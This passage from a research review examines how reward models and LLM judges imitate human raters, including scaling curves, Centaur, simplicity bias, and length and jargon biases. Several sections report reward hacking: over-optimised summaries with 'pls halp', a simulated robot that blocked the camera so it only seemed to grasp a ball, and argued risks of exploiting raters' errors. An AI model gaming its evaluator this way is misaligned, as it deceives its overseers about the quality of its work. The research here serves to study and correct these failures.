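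Some verdicts are more useful for training than others. One variant of the model also learned from how strongly people agreed about each comparison. With half the data, it scored 49.5%, about the same as the ordinary model scored with 70%. With a tenth of the data, it did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Another variant used raters' response times as a sign of how clear the choice was, but it did no better than a variant that used random numbers instead.

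*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* covers a much wider range of data. In this 2026 study, a "gold" reward stands in for the true evaluator, so the researchers can measure the real quality of any answer. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 preference pairs. Each model then chose the best of N answers, with N as high as 8,192, and the team recorded the greatest real improvement it achieved at any N. With M training pairs, the improvement closely followed

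a + b√(log M)

where a and b are constants. This curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation. A curve in log M did almost as well (99.0%), but one in √M managed only 80.3% and a straight line in M only 57.1%. Whatever the constants, the square-root-logarithmic curve puts half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 pairs at about 10,300 pairs. The company's ten thousand marks would take it roughly that far, and the other half would require nearly thirty times as many.

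Adding verdicts from other evaluators may not help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training reward models on most of the popular open preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did better than a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. One plausible reason is that preferences reverse between datasets, as they do on refusals. On PRISM, however, Shenfeld and colleagues found that more users and more pairs improved their reward model. It may help that their model has separate weights for each user, so it doesn't have to average out disagreements between users.

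### Copies of LLM judges, new questions and newer answers

An LLM judge repeats its verdicts more reliably than a person does, so its verdicts should be easier for another model to imitate. In 2023, Lianghui Zhu and co-authors fine-tuned JudgeLM, a family of open models, on 100,000 of GPT-4's judgments. They reported that the models agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, higher than the usual agreement between people. The test comparisons came from the same collection as the training data, where high agreement is easiest to achieve.

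*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) covers harder conditions. All the fine-tuned judges it tested lost some performance on questions they had not seen in training. Most also had trouble with answers from models newer than those in their training data, while answers from older models caused few problems. The company in our example faces the harder of these two cases, judging answers from newer models.

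Reward models can also face inputs quite unlike their training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the scores they give to a wide range of things with rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29, so the models and the visitors agreed on about 64% of pairs. Among the hundred things that visitors ranked lowest, tau was only 0.08, which means agreement on 54% of pairs. Some of this disagreement reflects a change of evaluator as well as topic, since the visitors saw pictures, could read the question in their own way and were not the raters whose choices the models had learned.

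### Centaur and choices in 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested imitation across a far wider range of tasks. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. The model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the person has done so far.

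The team measured fit by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores mean a better fit. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in experiments used for training | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
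| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar two-option task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Only the first row uses the training distribution. Centaur still outperformed plain Llama in the other three, which is good evidence that fine-tuning taught it something general about how people choose.

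Centaur's success at predicting people's choices is not evidence that their rules are short. Fine-tuning added only 0.15% to Llama's parameters, but that is still about 100 million parameters, which take up more than a billion bits at ordinary precision. It reduced the information needed to encode people's choices by about 0.2 bits per choice, or some two million bits over the whole dataset. A far more compact version of the same correction may exist, but Centaur can predict well without anyone having found it.

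Several critics argue that Centaur succeeds for the wrong reasons. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Centaur is given all the earlier ones, so it could predict the next choice without understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four without the task instructions, and also when given a false instruction always to answer J. When they removed everything but the choices, it beat those models on two.

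The false instruction is a weak test because the transcript that followed it showed people plainly not obeying it, so a good predictor of those people should have ignored it too. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it does use the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point to Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but he thought the critique had shifted the burden of proof. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* gives stronger evidence that Centaur relies on past choices, since the model underperformed on some tasks when those choices were removed from its input.

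Using the rater's previous marks isn't necessarily a mistake for an imitator, because one mark can influence the next. But the company wants the imitator to replace the rater, and then it will have no human marks to use.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. People switch options a few trials later. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simple learning model that switches in much the same way. But when Centaur had to choose for itself, it switched less reliably than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

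The two teams disagree about another gambling task, which was in Centaur's training data. Binz and colleagues found that when Centaur generated its own choices, it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues measured the share of best choices trial by trial and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not change its behaviour when it had more choices left. Centaur could still match people's average earnings with a different pattern of choices. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur did and also behaved more like them.

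Imperfect simulations may still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran them on Centaur instead of people and built theories from the results. The paper then tests the theories on ten human experiments and reports that such theories can generalise to people.

### Small changes in wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested judgments closer to a rater's. They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts and changed a word or two in each to give it a very different meaning. In one altered version, a man cuts off a village elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

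Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 for the originals and 0.61 for the altered versions. Plain Llama did about as well on the altered versions (0.64), so Centaur's training on ten million human choices from other experiments had not helped here. The clearest example comes from GPT-4o-mini, which did worse. People gave an average rating of 2.6 to a campaign to free "wrongfully convicted" prisoners and −1.35 to a campaign to free "rightfully convicted" ones. The model gave 3.86 and 3.81.

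The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people's average ratings of the original acts were all below −1.9 or above 2.3. A model that could only tell good acts from bad ones would also have had a very high correlation. The altered versions included many acts that people rated near zero, which take finer judgment to rate. All the models in the study are old, and a current one might well notice the changed words. But the test still shows that a model can seem almost perfect on familiar items and then miss a change that human raters would catch.

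### Why high accuracy does not identify the function

Another objection to Centaur is that it proposes no mechanism, which is why *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit procedure for planning ahead in one of the tasks, yet reproduces the mix of people who plan and people who don't. A company that only wants predictions could accept this, provided that an imitator with a different mechanism still matches the evaluators' verdicts when the answers being judged change.

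Two imitators that each match 95% of a rater's marks can disagree with each other on up to 10% of the test answers, and on any number of answers outside the test. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is when the number of judgments is enormous. In their data, people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers took twenty pretrained vision networks and fitted each to 4.5 million of these judgments by learning a linear transformation of its features. If S is the similarity between two transformed photographs, the fitted model predicts

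P(a is the odd one out) = e^(S(b,c)/T) / (e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T))

so photograph a is likely to be the odd one out when b and c are alike. The constant T sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted it until the simulated choices were as variable as people's, whose individual choices matched the majority of other people only 67.8% of the time. Several of the fitted networks came close to this limit, and no single one predicted people significantly better than all the others.

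They then ran a test in which they knew the right answer. One fitted network stood in for the human and generated new judgments. They trained all twenty networks, including that one, from scratch on some of these judgments and checked which best predicted the rest. If accuracy identifies the evaluator, the network that generated the judgments should predict best.

With a few thousand simulated judgments, the network that generated them was identified as the best match less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 judgments, it was identified less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it was identified in fewer than 80% of the simulations, and adding ten more networks lowered this to about 70%. The errors were systematic, with one network often identified as the best match for data that others had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights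 did not help. Less flexible fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgments.

The test photographs weren't used to fit the transformations, but they came from the same collection as those that were. The result is almost encouraging for step 4, because on that collection one network can predict another's judgments about as well as the original can, without sharing its features. But the winning network and the true source may disagree on other inputs. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on photographs from outside the training distribution, or on ones chosen to make the models disagree. Real studies are harder still, because the human mind isn't one of the candidate models.

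### Answers chosen to please the imitator

Developers usually use a reward model to select answers or to train a chatbot, and both processes search for answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose an imitator scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the other one, which is harmful, the highest possible score. This error matters little for a single random answer. But if the company generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 9.5% chance of keeping a harmful one. With 8,192 answers the chance is over 99.9%, even though the imitator is no less accurate on ordinary answers.

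Nisan Stiennon and co-authors observed a milder form of this in 2020, when they trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. As they let the language model move further from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the most optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

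This is why measuring the square-root-logarithmic curve required finding the best N for each reward model. The curve, which rises slowly, describes how much real improvement a developer can get by stopping at that N. A developer cannot find that N from learning curves based on ordinary test pairs.

### The dispute over learnable errors

An imitator can easily learn errors that follow a short rule, such as marking any mention of a weapon as harmful. This is reassuring for the four-step argument, but Eliezer Yudkowsky sees it as a danger in a list of reasons why advanced AI could be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", that the best predictor of their ratings will therefore reproduce those errors, and that a system that maximises the ratings will exploit them.

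Two writers debate this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. One asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. He imagines giving an AI system a trillion examples of happy situations, from picnics to hard work on a project. The system wouldn't learn exactly his concept of happiness, but from so many examples it might learn everything that matters about the concept.

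The other replies that a reward model can safely have small errors everywhere but no large ones, and that people's ratings have large errors in some situations. He agrees that the system would form a roughly human concept of happiness, but expects training on ratings to make it pursue high ratings rather than happiness.

Research on noisy labels gives the optimists only limited support. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones, because random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, as raters' systematic errors do. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people judged clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball, and the robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to have succeeded. Optimists can answer that this robot learned from scratch, whereas a chatbot starts from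 a pretrained model and usually stays close to it. Stiennon's results support them for small departures from the starting model, since people preferred the summaries produced by mild optimisation.

Both sides can accept step 4, but they disagree about what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to score well with the imitator. Accuracy on held-back marks cannot settle that. The direction of the rater's errors also matters. If the imitator has learned the weapon habit, the chatbot will avoid some harmless history lessons, a nuisance that users will notice. If the rater also tends to miss dangerous doses written in unfamiliar units, the imitator will learn that too, and training will favour answers that use those units whenever the units raise their scores. The two habits could be equally short to describe and equally rare in the ten thousand marks.

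## Experiments in which a model learns a simpler cue than the evaluator uses

An imitator can copy the rater's habits, such as marking any mention of a weapon as harmful, but it can also learn habits the rater never had. Suppose the rater ignores length, but most harmful answers in the company's data are long because they give detailed instructions, while most acceptable ones are short refusals. An imitator could then predict most of the marks from length alone. Length would be a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the training labels but is not what the labels should measure. Even if the rater's rule is fairly simple, as step 1 of the four-step argument requires, simplicity bias can lead the imitator to learn the shortcut instead, because the shortcut is simpler still.

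### Networks that ignore a better cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they knew how simple each cue was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternated over five bands of values, and a learner needed four cut-offs.

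Networks of several designs used only the first number. When the team shuffled that number between examples, the networks did no better than chance, but shuffling all the others at once had no effect. In one test, a network used a single simple number and ignored 249 banded ones. These networks were able to learn the bands, and made no errors when the simple number was missing.

In a similar experiment with pictures, each image showed either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks again relied only on the simpler cue, the digit, although one of them could learn to tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful cue.

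Another version of the experiment counts more strongly against step 4. The team made the simple number uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited accuracy from that number alone to 95%, and left the banded numbers perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the simple number and scored about 95% on new examples. They fitted between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the examples where the simple number was uninformative instead of learning the bands.

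Combining several networks did not help, because they all relied on the same cue, so comparing several imitators might not reveal a shortcut. The inputs in these experiments are artificial, partly because researchers had no general definition of a "feature" and so used data in which the features were obvious, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

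### When a shortcut becomes too expensive

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a theory of when a network gives up a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner stores a model p of the training labels and then whatever the model fails to predict. For N labels, the best model is the one with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

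Here L(p) is the model's description length, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that it needs compared with the best possible predictions. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data, so as data accumulates, the model with the smallest total changes from a short, crude one to a longer, more accurate one.

Suppose a length rule takes 50 bits to describe and needs 0.20 extra bits per mark, while a rule about the answer's content takes 1,050 bits to describe and needs no extra bits.

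| Marks | Total for the length rule | Total for the content rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,050 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,050 bits | 1,050 bits |

The content rule is 1,000 bits longer than the length rule but saves 0.20 bits per mark, so it gives a shorter total description after 5,000 marks. The company's 10,000 marks would be enough for the imitator to use the content rule. With 4,000 marks, it would use length, even though the content rule is short and predicts every mark.

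If the rater is perfectly consistent, 0.20 bits per mark corresponds to a cue that matches about 97% of the marks. Real cues are usually much weaker. Length alone predicts 59% of choices on Arena, which leaves 0.98 bits per choice unexplained, so a model would switch from length to a perfect content rule after only about 1,000 choices. Shortcuts last longer when raters are inconsistent. If even the content rule predicts only 74% of their choices, it leaves 0.83 bits per choice unexplained. Its advantage over length is then only 0.15 bits per choice, and the switch comes after about 6,700 choices.

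The theory may also explain why Shah's networks kept using the noisy number when they had enough data to learn the bands. The number was useless in a tenth of the examples, so relying on it took only 0.1 extra bits per example. If a network needs n examples to learn the bands, learning them takes roughly n bits at most, because guessing a yes/no label takes one bit. Using the bands then saves 0.1 bits per example, so it could take up to 10n examples to make up for those n bits.

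### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The pictures came from two groups, which the team calls environments. In the first group, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. If 75% of the pictures come from the first group, colour alone predicts 75% of the labels. The shape of the digit predicts all of them but takes longer to learn.

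The theory requires a description length for each cue. To estimate it, the team shuffled all the other cues, trained networks on larger and larger sets of examples, and measured how much worse each network predicted the next labels than the final network did. The estimate is the sum of these differences, so a cue that a network can learn from a few examples has a short description.

They then trained networks on pictures with all the cues intact. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. As the theory predicts, the networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many, and they switched sooner when colour was less reliable. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

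In this test, "simple" means "quick for this network to learn", which is close to the circular definition that would make step 2 of the argument automatically true. The prediction could still have been wrong, because the team measured how quickly the network learned each cue separately and then predicted which one it would use when the cues competed. To find the switching point, a company would have to measure how quickly its own imitator learns the rater's rule, and couldn't rely on how short the rule looks on paper.

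### When more data makes the imitator worse

The same formula predicts a second switch. In another version of the task, the last column of pixels in each picture held a watermark, one of 50 patterns used for that picture's group. The two groups were the same size, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The team also reversed 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match, so shape predicted only 85% of the labels. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify each picture's group, use that to interpret its colour, and predict every label.

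Memorising the watermarks takes many bits, but it saves about 0.61 bits per label. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and on watermarks when they had more. A network that uses shape will do as well as before on pictures from a new group, but one that uses watermarks will fail. Networks are therefore more likely to learn a simple shortcut when they have too little data, and a complicated one when they have too much data from the same sources.

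For a company, the sources could be chatbots. Suppose the content rule can't check every dose and so needs 0.05 extra bits per mark. A rule of 3,050 bits saves those bits by also identifying this year's chatbots from their phrasing and storing which of them tend to get doses wrong. This rule is 2,000 bits longer, so it gives a shorter total description only after 40,000 marks. The imitator would then switch to the longer rule, and would do better on held-back marks but could do worse on next year's chatbot. Collecting marks on more chatbots would delay the switch, because the imitator would have to memorise each one.

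There is some evidence that reward models' scores depend on which language model wrote an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, compared with the others. These measures correlated weakly with the scores of all five reward models tested. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

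Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to encode complex rules. If a pretrained network needed only 150 bits for the content rule, it would stop relying on length after 500 marks instead of 5,000. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to recognise a chatbot's style, so both switches might come sooner.

### Length and format in reward models

In the theory, the learner has to choose between cues, but a reward model can combine them, as Marty and colleagues acknowledge. If a length weight adds eight bits to the content rule but removes 0.01 bits per mark, it reduces the total number of bits after 800 marks. Reward models will therefore keep using length if it helps at all, and the question is whether they rely on it more than the labels justify.

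In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to add more of one feature while trying to keep the rest the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'.

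The results for formatting and jargon differed sharply. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. Both the models and the people who judged the rewritten pairs preferred structured answers much more strongly than that, and they disagreed with each other on only about 13% of the pairs. The models seem to have learned a real preference that other differences between the answers had partly hidden in the training data. For jargon, the labels favoured the more technical answer only 54.4% of the time, yet the models learned a preference for it that people did not share, and they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

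Some of this disagreement is noise, since the majority vote of three people can easily change when preferences are close. The rewritten pairs were also judged by different people from those who labelled the training data, so the models may have correctly learned that the original raters preferred jargon.

Fein and colleagues tested how answer length affects reward models, using school mathematics problems, where a right answer stays right when it is padded. They compared wrong answers of about 184 words with right answers of about 171 words and with padded versions of the right answers, which averaged 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance without padding but usually scored the right answer higher when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with padding, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected training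 data to remove the bias toward long answers, and this seems to have created a bias toward short ones.

Reinforcement learning can turn a moderate preference for length into much longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, increased its average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. This score was similar to or better than ordinary GRPO's, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for the improvement.

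Shortcuts can also build up when a chatbot helps to label its own training data. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in which a model repeatedly writes pairs of answers, a model judges them, and the first model trains on the result. With each round, the mix of features that the model favoured moved further from the mix in the original preferences. The team kept the mix stable by assigning features to new questions in their original proportions and writing them into the model's instructions. This also reduced the growth in answer length, though the team had not designed it to do so.

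### What balancing and penalties achieve

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. If the longer answer wins 59 of every 100 comparisons, the company can drop 18 of those wins at random, leaving 41 wins for longer answers and 41 for shorter ones. Length alone then saves no bits in encoding the results, so adding a length rule only makes the total description longer. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a method that adds a length term to the reward during training so that the rest of the model can learn quality.

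Balancing can also teach the imitator to value completeness less, since complete answers tend to be longer. Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and co-authors, who observed that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and make results worse.

Data that are balanced overall can also be unbalanced for particular questions. If longer answers tend to win for recipes and lose for greetings, a model that recognises the topic can still use length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a published correction that adjusts a reward model's scores for length. With all questions pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question on one benchmark, the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three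 of them the correlation was stronger than before.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a more direct method. They rewrote rejected answers to add a feature such as jargon, then trained the reward models to reject the new versions too. The table shows how this changed the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with people.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
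| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method helped most with features that the models had favoured much more than people did. The models had already matched people on formatting, but the method trained them to penalise it even though people wanted it.

Fein and colleagues instead removed the direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers, the average size of the correlation between length and reward across answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the quality of the chosen answers improved for four of the five models. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely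 to agree when the user was right.

### Penalties that move the problem elsewhere

Cues tend to occur together, so removing one can make a chatbot rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues compared training a small chatbot against a reward model with and without a penalty for each token.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
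| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change, so checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm. Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues' results support the second point, since a hedge in front of the right answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the chatbot get the facts right, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of hedging.

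Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes too much, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the starting chatbot. The outcome depends on the answers that chatbot writes once it is trained against the corrected reward, and the test set may not include them. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select answers, then measuring quality and several other cues in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed the right amount of bias without moving it elsewhere.

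### Whose shortcut it is

A reward model that scores long answers higher may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned correctly that its raters prefer long answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone can't fully identify which cues are spurious. To learn more, a company could pad answers, as in the tests of LLM judges, and show both versions to the reward model and to the rater whose judgments trained it. If only the model's verdict changes, the model has learned a shortcut that the rater doesn't use. As in those tests, the company also has to allow for verdicts that change when the same answers are judged again.

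Existing marks can also help if the company separately checks the cases where the cue and the rater disagree. In the worked example, the length rule contradicts about 3 marks in 100, so a thousand held-back marks would contain about 30 such cases. An imitator that uses only length would get all of them wrong and still be about 97% accurate overall.

Another test is to train imitators on different numbers of marks. If the preference for long answers fades as the number grows, it was probably the imitator's shortcut, because a preference the rater has would remain. A preference that grows is harder to interpret. The imitator may be learning a subtle habit of the rater's, or it may have passed the second switch and begun to use a cue tied to particular chatbots. The company can check by asking the same rater to mark answers from a chatbot that was not in the training data. If the cue no longer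 predicts the marks, it came from the chatbots in the training data.
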